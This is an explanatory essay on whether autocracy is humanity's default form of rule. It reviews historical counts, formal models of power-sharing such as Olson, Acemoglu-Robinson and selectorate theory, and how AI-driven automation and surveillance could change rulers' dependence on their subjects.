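# Is dictatorship the default? Technology, coercive power and the lessons of nuclear governance for AI

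## What it means to call dictatorship the default

Dictatorship, or autocracy, is rule by one person or a small group whom the ruled can neither remove nor reliably check. Many writers hold that it is the default form of government, meaning the one most societies have lived under, and that modern democracy is a recent and fragile departure from it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given this claim practical importance. If rulers share power because they need ordinary people to work, fight and pay taxes, machines that could replace those people could remove the reason for sharing it. Nuclear weapons are a natural comparison because they are an earlier technology that gave a few governments enormous destructive power and that states then tried to control.

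In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) called democracies "blips in history". He wrote that monarchies and oligarchies have been far more common, and that liberal democracy succeeded in the 20th century because of technological conditions that may not last. He gave two reasons. First, the masses of the 20th century had a vital role in the economy and could turn it into political power, but people replaced by machines may lose both. Second, he treated democracy and dictatorship as rival systems for processing data. With 20th-century technology, nobody could handle all the information that reached a single center, so countries that spread decisions among many people outperformed the Soviet Union. Machine learning improves as its users pool more data, so centralization may become an advantage. Either argument could hold without the other, since a dictatorship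 could process information well and still need its subjects' labor.

Adam Gopnik put the same idea more bluntly in *The New Yorker* in January 2021. He wrote that over thousands of years of history, humankind's default condition has been "some sort of autocracy", and that we should therefore ask what has ever suspended it. The journalist Gwynne Dyer, who quoted the passage in the Cyprus Mail (2021), answered that this was the wrong question because the default is democracy. Dyer argued that almost every dictator stages fake elections to look legitimate, while no elected leader pretends to be a tyrant. He also argued that for hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than the period Gopnik described, people lived in small hunter-gatherer bands and settled matters by discussion among equals. In his account, autocracy came with the first mass societies because tens of thousands of people couldn't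 decide anything together without mass communication. Printing and widespread literacy made this possible, and the democratic revolutions followed.

The point about fake elections shows what people now regard as legitimate rather than how they live, and Dyer conceded that it did not hold before the 18th century. The anthropologist Erich Kolig (2026) challenged the point about foragers in *No evidence democracy 'natural'*, replying that archaeology offers no firm evidence that mammoth hunters were equals. Recent foragers are not relics of the Stone Age either, because they adapted to particular environments, including, for some, poor land onto which others had pushed them. In the Australian Aboriginal societies that Kolig studied, older men with religious expertise held power over life and death. His reply removes much of Dyer's evidence without establishing the opposite, so the prehistoric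 part of the count remains unsettled. Dyer has also made the starting date harder to fix. In *Peace on Earth?*, a January 2026 column for the Otago Daily Times, he supposed that our distant ancestors lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do, before the egalitarian bands. If the count starts with those ancestors, the default may change again.

Much of the disagreement between Dyer and Harari is over words. Both make the form of government depend on technology, and Dyer's default is also conditional. In a later column, Dyer (2021) warned that if differences of wealth and power grow too great, consent collapses and autocracy returns.

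### Kinds of democracy

The political scientist David Stasavage (2020) distinguishes early democracy from modern democracy in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*. In an early democracy, the ruler must govern with a council or assembly, but there are no modern elections or universal suffrage. The council's members are independent of the ruler, who needs their consent or help. French missionaries found such a system among the Huron of North America in the 1630s, with central and local councils in which women took part. Another example is Tlaxcala, in Mexico, whose government Hernán Cortés compared to that of Venice or Genoa. In a modern democracy, leaders win office in fair elections in which most adults may vote. Far more people can take part than in an early democracy, but most do so only on election day.

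Stasavage considers early democracy common enough, in every region of the world, to call it a naturally occurring condition of human societies. He admits that his definition includes governments the Greeks would have called oligarchies, but defends it by arguing that the few men at the center often had to face a wider assembly at home. Democracy was common before the modern era if a council of elders is enough to qualify, but almost absent if all adults must have the vote. Dyer's leaderless bands fit neither definition, because they had no ruler for a council to restrain.

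### Three claims in one word

Calling dictatorship the default can mean three things. The frequency claim is that dictatorship has been the most common form of rule. The drift claim is that societies slide into dictatorship when nothing prevents them. The dependence claim is that dictatorship results when rulers do not need the people they rule. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

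The evidence for the frequency claim depends on whether we count countries or people. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) used the V-Dem project's worldwide ratings of governments to count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. But 74% of the world's people lived in the autocracies, because these included India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan. A count over five thousand years would depend far more on such choices, because records are patchy and borders shifted.

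In Scientific American's *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all-powerful rulers*, the archaeologist Gary Feinman describes more than a thousand years of collective government at Monte Albán, a city in the Mexican region of Oaxaca. After that period, he says, statues glorifying individual rulers appear, along with signs that they inherited their position. The long period of collective government is evidence against the frequency claim, but the later shift to individual rulers fits the drift claim well.

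Western Europe after the fall of Rome fits the dependence claim but counts against the drift claim. For more than a millennium, kings bargained with assemblies because they were too weak to do otherwise, even though nobody was guarding a democratic constitution. Philip the Fair, who ruled France from 1285 to 1314, is known as a centralizer, but he had a permanent central staff of a few dozen people and no standing army, so he negotiated for his revenue with one local group after another. A defender of drift can fairly reply that royal weakness was what prevented autocracy, but that reply makes drift the same claim as dependence.

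China is a difficult case for the dependence claim, at least in its simplest form. According to Stasavage, the Shang kings of the second millennium BCE already inherited the throne by a strict rule that gave no council a say, and autocracy remained the pattern, which fits the frequency claim. But Chinese emperors did need their subjects' produce. In 1086 the Song state took more than ten times as large a share of the economy as the English or French crown did around 1300. Stasavage argues that taxpayers gained little power in return because officials could survey the fields, grade the soil and set the tax themselves, without having to ask. So dependence gives people leverage only when the ruler needs cooperation that they can withhold.

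### Whom a ruler needs

Almost every ruler needs soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to administer them, taxpayers to fund the government and informants to report what people are doing. These people give the ruler coercive power, the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it, and informational power, the ability to learn what people do and think and to shape what they know and believe. One kind of power can partly replace the other. According to Harari, for example, microphones, cameras, drones and spy software let Israel control roughly 2.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank with surprisingly few soldiers.

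Informational power used to take a great deal of labor. *AI and democracy*, by the economist Lionel Page (2026), reports that toward the end the Stasi, East Germany's political police, had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants for a population of about 16 million, or about one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. Each watcher drew pay or favors, and each could have shirked, lied or revealed secrets. Page worries that AI could monitor every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

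Taxpayers matter less to a ruler who has external revenue, meaning income from sources he can control without the population's cooperation, such as mines, trade routes, estates or war booty. Feinman argues that such rulers seldom have to terrorize their citizens. They pay a few people to guard a mine or a river and mostly ignore everyone else.

Officials can take the place of councils, as they quickly did after the early Islamic conquests. Leaders in Arabia had governed by consultation, partly because nomads who disliked a decision could move away. The conquerors then took over Iraq, where the Sasanian Empire had recently built a bureaucracy to tax rich farmland, and the caliphs could use it to collect revenue without consulting anybody. Stasavage thinks that if the conquest had come a century earlier, there would have been no bureaucracy to inherit, and the region's political history might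 have been very different. Officials do not always obey, though. Feinman notes that China's examination-trained bureaucrats, who kept loyalties to their home towns, often limited the emperor's power to some degree.

The bargain is clearest with soldiers. Rulers who could not simply force men to fight offered them political rights. A technology therefore matters politically when it changes how many soldiers, officials, taxpayers or informants a ruler needs, or how easily they can refuse. A weapon that is useful only to a mass army makes a ruler depend more on a large share of ordinary men, while one that a few specialists can operate reduces that dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this argument furthest, claiming that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation.

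### What the evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the problem. A formal model, which describes rulers and subjects in equations and works out what each would choose, can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but the assumptions still have to be checked against the world. Counts of past societies show how common a form of rule has been and what tended to accompany it. Statistical studies of weapons can establish whether armies and regimes changed together across many countries, though seldom which change caused the other. A natural experiment can isolate a cause, usually in one place and period. Observing governments that already use AI shows what rulers want from it and what current systems can do for them, but not what better systems would allow. For conditions that have never existed, there are only reasoned forecasts. For example, *Paths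 to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The author acknowledges that this figure mixes gut estimates with a simple model, so it is not a measurement, though it does make the reasoning easier to criticize.

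Several statistical terms recur in this literature. A correlation is a tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together, which statisticians score from −1 (one always falls as the other rises, along a straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, scored 40 cases from 31 past polities on an index of autocracy. They could not observe power directly, so they used proxies, observable stand-ins such as the size of the palace or the presence of an open plaza. Suppose you had to guess each society's score knowing only the average. You would make errors. Now suppose you also knew each society's population and could guess from the best-fitting straight line. R² is the proportion by which the second method shrinks the total squared error:

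R² = 1 − (squared error using the line ÷ squared error using the average)

For population (on a logarithmic scale), R² was 0.112, so knowing a society's size removed only about 11% of the error. For external revenue, R² was 0.537, so knowing it removed more than half. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so the correlations are about 0.33 and 0.73. These figures don't establish what causes what. Income from mines may make rulers less dependent on their subjects, or rulers who already have that independence may use it to seize mines.

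One way around this is to look for causes that no ruler chose. *Origins of Early Democracy* (Ahmed and Stasavage, 2020) proposes that councils arise where rulers cannot tell how much their people produce, and tests the idea using local variation in how well land suits farming. According to *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Visnjic, 2020), a similar test in Stasavage's book used unpredictable harvests as a proxy for a ruler's ignorance, and regions with such harvests were significantly more likely to have council government. Council government cannot have caused differences in soil, but soil might affect politics in other ways, for example by scattering settlements.

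A natural experiment comes closer to a laboratory trial. Chance or geography exposes some people to a cause and not others, which lets researchers estimate its effect. Suppose hills block a government radio station's signal from reaching some villages. If the villages are otherwise alike, the radio probably explains any difference in their politics. But people with a signal still decide whether to listen, and the ruler's admirers may listen more. To deal with this, researchers use an instrumental variable, something that changes people's exposure to the cause and affects the outcome in no other way. In this example, the hills can be the instrumental variable. Suppose 60% of households listen in the open villages and 20% in the sheltered ones, and support for the ruler is 54% and 50% respectively. Listening is 40 percentage points higher in the open villages and support is 4 points higher,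 so the estimated effect is 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points for a household that listens because it has a signal. If the hills also kept out the police, and this affected support, the estimate would be wrong, and researchers couldn't detect the error from these figures.

A base rate is how often something has occurred in comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate. If 18 of 20 similar states were dictatorships, the starting estimate for the next one is 90%. The argument that democracy will probably recede because states have mostly been dictatorships relies on a base rate, and Gopnik and Dyer disagree largely about which cases to count. The rate of dictatorship is high across recorded history but about one half among V-Dem's countries in 2025. A base rate is also useful only to the extent that the future resembles the past. If machines change how many people a ruler needs, the old cases become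 a less reliable guide, including the ones that favor dictatorship.

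## Models of when rulers share power

When base rates are a poor guide, it helps to understand why rulers have shared power, so that we can work out what happens when one condition changes. Economists and political scientists have built formal models for this purpose. In the four most relevant to technology, a ruler shares power because no faction can defeat the others, the poor might revolt, he depends on a large coalition, or he cannot see what there is to tax.

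### The stationary bandit

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson assumed that rulers care only about their own income. He got the idea while reading about 1920s China, where warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also used his army against bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson argued that a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, so his victims have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit monopolizes theft in one place and turns it into regular taxation. He collects more by taking only part of what people earn, because they then keep working and saving. He also gains from keeping order, since he gets a share of whatever extra they produce.

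Olson thought that governments of large populations usually began this way. In a band of 50 or 100 people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace, so the families can keep order by agreement, much as Dyer describes. In a society of a million, anyone who tried to create order would bear the whole burden of their effort and receive about a millionth of the benefit.

Olson used simple arithmetic to compare an autocrat with a ruling majority. If the tax rate that raises the most revenue is one third, the last dollar an autocrat collects at that rate discourages so much work that national income falls by $3. He loses a third of that in tax receipts, so he breaks even and stops there. A ruling majority that also earns a third of national income in the market would lose $2 from the same last dollar, one in tax receipts and one in earnings, so it prefers a lower tax. Olson didn't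 conclude that democracies always take less, because a lobby whose members have 1% of a country's earning capacity can profit from a policy that costs society almost a hundred times what the lobby gains.

The autocrat's restraint also depends on how long he expects to stay in power. If he cares only about the next year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, which makes him a roving bandit again. He can promise not to seize assets, but no court can enforce the promise.

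In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted the whole comparison because it treats dictators as profit maximizers, and he gave Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson did allow that autocrats spend their takings on armies, prestige and conquest, but a ruler who destroys his own tax base for an ideology doesn't fit the model. In *Historical Government* (2025), a review of the origins of early governments, Heldring argues that they also varied more than the bandit story suggests.

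In Olson's model, democracy becomes likely when the people who overthrow an autocrat would each like to replace him but none is strong enough. Misery does not produce it, since each subject would bear the risks of rebellion and share the benefits with everyone else. Even when no one can replace the autocrat, each leader may set up a small autocracy of his own, unless the factions live so mixed together that they cannot divide the territory. Olson's example is England in 1689. The civil wars had produced no lasting winner, so the groups that drove out the king agreed on a Parliament that included them all, though most people got the vote only much later. The groups protected themselves from one another with independent judges and a Bill of Rights.

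Olson's argument is the best theoretical case for the drift claim. As he put it, there is never a shortage of strong men who would enjoy a fortune in tax receipts, so autocracy returns unless force stays dispersed. The argument also implies that a weapon allowing one faction to overpower the rest could end a democracy, even if the winner still needed everybody's taxes.

### Why a promise may not be enough

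The masses hardly ever act in Olson's model, but *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) makes them central. In its model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can sometimes threaten revolution. Such threats are rare and brief, because people have to organize and build momentum, and the army has to be unable or unwilling to stop them. When a threat arises, the elite can use force, offer concessions such as higher taxes on the rich, or extend the vote.

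Offering benefits seems a smaller sacrifice than giving up power, but it creates a commitment problem. The elite promises to share its income while the crowd is in the street, but has no reason to keep paying once the crowd has gone home. The poor can foresee this and may revolt anyway. Extending the vote changes who will set taxes in later years, so the poor no longer have to rely on the elite's word. The vote is harder to take back than benefits because parties and unions form around elections and will fight to keep them, and because the majority may gain some control over the army. Earl Grey told the British Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

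In a separate paper, Acemoglu and Robinson give another reason why small concessions can fail. The poor may take them as a sign of weakness and demand more, which leaves the elite to choose between repression and full democracy.

### The conditions for democracy

In the one-period version of the model, the rich make up a share δ of the population and receive a share θ of total income. If average income is 100, each rich person earns 100θ/δ and each poor person earns 100(1 − θ)/(1 − δ).

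In a revolution the poor take everything, but the fighting destroys a share μ of total income. Each poor person ends up with 100(1 − μ)/(1 − δ). This is more than he had before if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, so revolt pays when

θ > μ

In a democracy, voters set a tax rate τ on all incomes and divide the proceeds equally. Taxation wastes a share C of total income, for example by discouraging work, so each person gets back 100(τ − C). For a rich person, this payment equals a fraction (τ − C)δ/θ of his original income, because δ/θ is the ratio of average income to his own. Democracy therefore costs him a fraction τ − (τ − C)δ/θ of his income.

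If the elite represses instead, it pays no tax but loses a fraction κ of its income. It prefers repression to democracy when this loss is the smaller one:

κ < κ* = τ(1 − δ/θ) + Cδ/θ

To calculate κ*, suppose C = τ²/2, so that waste grows faster than the tax. Raising the tax slightly costs a poor voter an amount proportional to his income, which is (1 − θ)/(1 − δ) times the average, and brings him an amount proportional to 1 − τ. His preferred tax makes these amounts equal, so τ = (θ − δ)/(1 − δ).

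Suppose the rich are 10% of the population and earn half of all income. Each rich person earns 500 and each poor person about 56. The poor are the majority, so they set a tax of 44%, and everyone gets about 35 back. Each poor person ends up with about 65 and each rich person with 312, a loss of 38%, so κ* is about 0.38. If the rich instead earn 90% of all income, voters choose a tax of 89% and κ* rises to about 0.83, meaning the elite will accept more than twice the proportional cost to avoid democracy.

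The earlier example, in which the rich have half of all income, also illustrates the commitment problem. If a revolution would destroy 45% of the economy, a poor person would get about 61 from revolt, more than the 56 he has now but less than the 65 he would have in a democracy. The elite could promise the tax that voters would choose, but if there is only an even chance that it will keep its word, the promise is worth 60.5 on average, and he revolts. Giving him the vote would prevent this, and the elite grants it as long as repression would cost more than 38% of its income. If he thought the chance was at least 56%, he would accept the promise and the elite would keep its power.

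Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy is most likely at middling levels of inequality. In a very equal society the poor have too little to gain from a revolution, which is how they explain the weak pressure for democracy in Singapore. In a very unequal society the elite has too much to lose from democracy and represses instead, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue it long did in El Salvador and South Africa. Democracy also fails if revolution is so rewarding to the poor that giving them the vote would not prevent it. The elite then represses, however costly that is. In the example, this happens when revolution would destroy less than 41% of income.

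They also work out a version with many periods, in which the poor can threaten revolution only in some. The elite pays benefits when there is a threat and stops when it passes. Let q be the chance of a threat in any later period, and suppose people value each period's income at 90% of the one before. Temporary benefits are then worth a fraction 1 − 0.9(1 − q) of permanent ones. If q is 40%, the fraction is 46%, too low to prevent the revolution in the example. If q is 80%, the fraction is 82%, and the poor accept the benefits without the vote. So a well-organized working class, which can threaten revolution often, may be less likely to get the vote, because the elite has to keep its promises anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, with the strongest labor movement in 19th-century Europe, built a welfare state under a very limited democracy, while Britain and France extended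 the vote more fully.

Repression is more attractive to the elite in the many-period version, because the elite pays for it only when there is a threat, whereas democracy costs it something in every period. With q at 40%, the elite will accept a loss from repression of up to 82% of its income in each period of crisis, compared with 38% in the one-period version. The one-period figure may therefore greatly understate how attractive repression is.

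### Cheaper repression and hopeless revolts

Technology can change these results in two ways that would look very different from outside. In the one-period example, an elite that would lose half its income by repressing grants the vote instead. If surveillance and automated weapons reduce that loss to 20%, the elite keeps 400 per person by repressing, compared with 312 in a democracy, so it represses. The poor are as angry and as able to fight as before. If repression also takes 20% of their income, as the model assumes for simplicity, each poor person has about 44 instead of the 65 he would have had with the vote.

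In the original model, a revolution always succeeds if enough people take part. If it instead succeeds with probability s and defeated rebels end up with nothing, while the cost of repression stays at half, the poor gain from revolting when s(1 − μ) > 1 − θ. With half of income in rich hands and 45% of the economy at risk, s has to exceed about 91%. If s is slightly above that, the elite can still prevent revolt with temporary benefits. If s is lower, the elite doesn't need to pay benefits or arrest anyone, and the poor stay at 56. A lack of visible repression is therefore weak evidence that a government has its people's consent.

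This version of the model covers countries that are not yet democracies and assumes that democracy, once established, is permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson drop that assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, where the rich may stage a coup because democracy taxes them more, and very unequal societies may swing between the two systems. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) starts from the requirement that those who control the government must want to hold regular elections. Citizens in his model can always protest or rebel. If protest no longer threatened governments, established democracies would lose some of the protection it gives them too.

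In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, the poor's only source of power is revolt. Incomes are fixed, so the elite loses nothing if workers become unnecessary. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most work that people now do, could make repression cheaper and could also reduce the need for soldiers and educated workers, and treats these as separate dangers. In the model, automation would raise θ, the elite's share of income, if it moved income from workers to owners. The poor would then have more to gain from revolution, and the elite would pay more to prevent democracy.

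### The size of the winning coalition

Treating the elite as a single actor is a large simplification, because most rulers have to worry about their own supporters. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory, a formal model of these supporters. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group of them whose support keeps the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is a large part of it, while in a military regime the coalition may be a handful of officers.

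The leader wants to stay in office and keep as much money as possible. She can spend on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards for her coalition. In one example, she has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If her coalition has 10 members, she can instead give each of them $100, which they prefer. If it has 100 members, she can give each only $10, so they prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to a coalition of 50. A leader with a large coalition therefore governs better even if she is just as self-interested.

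The size of the selectorate affects loyalty. A challenger can promise to reward anyone who deserts the leader, but once in office he will choose the supporters he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. The chance that a deserter ends up among them is W/S. If 10 supporters come from a selectorate of 20, it is 50%, and if they come from a selectorate of 1,000, it is 1%. In the second case the leader can pay her supporters much less because they have so much to lose by deserting. A leader therefore does best with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate. This suggests another use for the fake elections that Dyer noticed, since giving everyone a nominal vote makes each important supporter easier to replace.

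Replacing soldiers and officials with machines could reduce W. If S stayed the same, the model implies fewer public goods and greater loyalty among insiders. But the model doesn't explain what determines W, so it can't show by itself that machines would reduce it. For example, a ruler may find it harder to do without a general who commands ten thousand robots than one who commands the same number of men.

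In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) added the threat of revolution and let leaders change the institutions. They pointed out that a free press and freedom of assembly make an economy more productive but also help rebels to organize. Suppressing these freedoms therefore reduces revenue much more for a government that depends on taxes than for one that depends on oil or foreign aid. Consistent with this reasoning, their statistical tests found that governments with oil or aid income tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while others tended to provide more public goods and democratize. Income from machines that needed few workers would resemble oil income in this respect, though less so if developing and running the machines depended on thousands of engineers who could leave.

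They also criticized Acemoglu and Robinson's model for not allowing a ruler to buy off some of the poor. A ruler who can recruit a tenth of the population as loyal police may never have to choose between granting democracy and facing revolution.

### Taxing what the ruler cannot see

In all three models so far, the ruler knows what there is to take. Ahmed and Stasavage drop that assumption, and in their model a council is one way for the ruler to deal with not knowing.

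Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and needs 50 to survive. Good and bad years are equally common. A ruler who could see the harvest would take 50 sacks in good years and 10 in bad ones, an average of 30. If he can't see it and always demands 50, the villagers starve or leave in the first bad year. If he always demands 10, he gives up 40 sacks every good year. If a village council offers to report the harvest honestly and pay 30 in good years and 10 in bad ones, he gets an average of 20. That is more than the villagers would pay at a flat 10, so they will want something in return, such as a say in how he spends the grain.

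The ruler could also send officials to measure the harvest. He could then take the full 30 sacks without consulting anyone, so he prefers officials to the council if they cost less than 10 sacks a year. Ahmed and Stasavage also treat bureaucracy as a substitute for a council, which fits the example of the Chinese officials who graded the soil. Anything that makes measurement cheaper, from land surveys to software that reads every bank transaction, weakens the council's position.

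The villagers keep some leverage if they can leave. A Cato Institute review of Stasavage's book gives the example of colonial North America, where governors, including those sent by London merchant companies, had to consult the colonists, partly because labor was scarce and the colonists had plenty of land to move to. Better measurement would not have helped the governors much, because the colonists could still have left.

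### How well the models fit history

The theory that rulers democratize because they fear revolt is the most tested, with mixed results. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined each transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 for distributive conflict, a struggle between elites and masses over who gets what. They found it in just over half. Many of these transitions took place in very unequal countries, where Acemoglu and Robinson would expect repression. Fewer than a third of the democracies that collapsed did so because of such conflict.

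A defender of the model could reply that elites sometimes give way before anyone marches, so the absence of open conflict proves little. But this fits badly with Acemoglu and Robinson's own discussion of latent threats, where they note that Hugo Chávez made no concessions in Venezuela until strikes and demonstrations took place. Fear of the poor seems to be one common route to democracy among several. Von Knebel thinks it is unlikely to have been the driving force, partly because democracy is hardly more common where citizens own many guns. Gun ownership is a weak test of this model, though, because strikes and riots count as threats too.

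Ben Ansell and David Samuels proposed a different conflict in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). In their account, the people who push for democracy are usually newly rich or middle-class groups who have property but no political power, and who fear that the government will take their property. They want a parliament to restrain the ruler, and redistribution to the poor is a minor concern. When industry makes new groups rich, income inequality rises and so does the demand for democracy, whereas unequal ownership of land is a sign that the old elite is still strong. In Ansell and Samuels's statistical results, income inequality favored democratization and land inequality hindered it.

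I find it hard to see how fear of the poor could explain those two opposite effects, so this is a serious challenge to Acemoglu and Robinson.

Their model can explain the effect of land. Land is easy to tax, so its owners have more to fear from voters. The effect of income is harder to reconcile with a model in which great inequality leads to repression.

The commitment problem remains despite this criticism, because it also arises among the powerful. In 1688 the English Parliament removed James II with the help of a Dutch army. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the Dutch were not going to send an army every time Parliament wanted one, so Parliament used its brief advantage to gain lasting control over royal finances. Sharing power isn't the only solution, though. Fleck and Hanssen (2011) use a model, which they apply to ancient Greece, to show that an elite unable to commit to policies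 that promote growth may install a single ruler who favors those policies. They argue that this can turn out to be a step toward democracy.

The models also leave out ideas about how to restrain a ruler. In *Missing Discussions*, Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr (2023) contrast Western political thought, which has justified institutional limits on rulers since ancient Greece, with the Islamic tradition. They find that writers in the Islamic tradition recognized the danger of abuse but developed no comparable case for such limits. People with leverage over a ruler may not use it to demand a parliament if nobody has proposed one.

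The model also omits divisions within the security forces. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that their basic model has no army with interests of its own, and in the version used here repression always works. In December 1989 the Romanian government ordered its army to stop the protests, but the army sided with the protesters and only the secret police stayed loyal. Six months earlier, Chinese troops had obeyed similar orders in Beijing. Using a single number for the cost of repression leaves out this uncertainty about whether troops will obey. It also leaves out the ruler's ignorance of what frightened people really think, which scholars call the dictator's dilemma.

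Foreign pressure can change whether rulers share power even if the domestic balance of power stays the same. Olson excluded Germany, Italy and Japan from his theory because the victors of the Second World War more or less demanded democracy there. Foreign governments can also punish repression with sanctions and isolation, as they did in South Africa, and cheaper surveillance would not reduce those penalties.

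## Counts of past societies: how common one-person rule has been

In 2021, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, set out the base-rate argument for pessimism about democracy. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time nearly all of them were dictatorships. Democracies in which a large part of the population can vote have been common for only about two hundred years, with a serious reversal partway through. Before that, any trend was away from democracy, as states with democratic features tended to lose them when they expanded or came under the control of larger states. People living a thousand years ago therefore had little reason to expect democracy to become common.

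Two centuries is not long for a social trend. Witch-hunting grew rapidly in Europe early in the 16th century, killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and had nearly disappeared by the early 18th. Democracy in ancient Greece also lasted only a few centuries. Other trends have lasted longer, including the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of states. Garfinkel estimated that if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than when he wrote.

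A reader objected that nobody has counted how often such trends reverse, and preferred to stay closer to even odds until someone had. Even if only 5% of them reversed, history would still contain plenty of examples of reversal. A catalogue of historical trends would help but would be hard to compile fairly. A fashion that lasted 50 years in the Roman Empire may have left no record, so the trends that historians remember are probably more durable than most.

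Even without a catalogue, a simple rule gives a figure close to Garfinkel's. Suppose we are observing democracy at a random point in its lifetime. The chance that something t years old will last at least another y years is then

t ÷ (t + y)

With 200 years behind it, democracy has a 200 ÷ 1,200, or about 17%, chance of lasting another 1,000. It will last that long only if we are now in the first sixth of its lifetime, and the chance of that is one in six. This leaves an 83% chance that its run will end within that time. The agreement with Garfinkel only weakly supports him, because the rule is based on age alone. In 1650, it would have given the printing press, then about 200 years old, the same 17%. It also doesn't account for the possibility that democracy ends and later returns.

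Garfinkel's count starts with the first states, so it leaves out most of human history, when nobody lived in one.

### Foragers and chiefs

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm gave the best-known account of how small groups manage without a ruler. In his account, foragers have an urge to dominate but dislike being dominated even more, so the group combines against anyone who starts giving orders. They begin with gossip and mockery, then ignore or desert him, and as a last resort kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the many keep the would-be boss down. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, people belittle a successful hunter's kill so that he won't think of himself as a chief. This equality takes constant effort, so Boehm's foragers offer some support for the drift claim as well as evidence against the frequency claim.

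In 2015 Herbert Gintis, Carel van Schaik and Boehm proposed that weapons had made this control possible. A strong male ape can bully the others at modest risk, since killing him would take a long and dangerous fight. Once early humans hunted with spears and sharp stones, even a weak member of the group could kill the strongest while he slept. Leaders therefore had to persuade, especially since people depended on one another to hunt and raise children. Dominance returned much later, when leaders could use stored wealth to keep followers who would protect them. The argument is plausible but difficult to test. Archaeologists have found wooden spears hundreds of thousands of years old, but they can't tell from them who gave orders to whom.

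Like Kolig, the anthropologists Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki think this picture of small, mobile and equal bands relies on unrepresentative foragers. Where foragers still held rich coasts and rivers, some lived in large permanent settlements with nobles and hereditary chiefs. The Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly from fishing, had a king. People also occupied productive coasts before farming began, so Singh and Glowacki expect societies varied then too. The Kwakiutl of the northwest coast of North America fit their argument. They had no formal taxes, but Stasavage says their chiefs regularly took up to half of what people caught. In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline*, he names them as a small society with strong chiefs and less evidence of councils.

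Singh and Glowacki make a strong case that early societies varied, but they can't say what share had chiefs. The base rate of one-person rule remains unknown for more than nine tenths of our species' existence.

### What the ethnographic samples contain

Better figures exist for societies that anthropologists, missionaries and travelers described firsthand. In the 1960s George Peter Murdock and his colleagues began collecting these descriptions in two databases. The Ethnographic Atlas covers more than 1,200 societies, and the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample covers 186 of them in greater detail. Murdock's team chose the 186 to be as independent of one another as possible. Most of the descriptions date from the late 19th and early 20th centuries, although some are much older.

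Ahmed and Stasavage report in *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* that about 60% of the roughly 160 societies with usable information had a council at the local or central level. Of the societies in the sample, 6% had no government above the household, and another 38% had none above the local community. Councils existed in slightly more than half of communities but only about a third of central governments. Stasavage considered whether Europeans might have introduced them. If so, councils should have been more common among peoples who had borrowed more foreign words, but they were not.

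Looking at how societies chose their local headman gives a much lower figure. *The Indigenous Roots of Representative Democracy* (Bentzen, Hariri and Robinson, 2014) used Murdock's data on 910 societies. In 509 of them, or 56%, the headman inherited his position. Only 187, or 21%, chose him by election or consensus, and 102 had no headman. In the rest, he owed his position to age, wealth, influence or a higher authority. The share choosing by election or consensus was 62% in Europe, 31% in North America and 9% in Africa.

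The two figures are compatible because a hereditary headman may still have to govern with a council. The categories also simplify actual practice. Huron chiefs came from particular lineages, but their people chose among the candidates, so a researcher could reasonably record the method of selection as either inheritance or consensus.

Ahmed and Stasavage used the smaller sample to test their theory that councils arise where rulers can't tell how much people produce. For each society, they estimated how many calories a hectare could yield in each of nine neighboring squares of land, each about 10 kilometers across. They used the standard deviation of these estimates to measure how much the land varied. Councils were more common where the land varied more. In most versions of the test, the coefficient was about 0.06 on a nearly logarithmic scale, so doubling the variation went with an increase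 of about four percentage points in the chance of a council (0.06 × ln 2 ≈ 0.04).

The effect is modest, and it becomes less certain when they compare only societies with the same principal crop. The coefficient is then 0.052, and the margin of error is too wide to rule out chance. A better test uses the exchange of crops across the Atlantic after 1492, which changed what each place could grow without any ruler planning it. Councils were somewhat more common where the new crops had made the land more variable.

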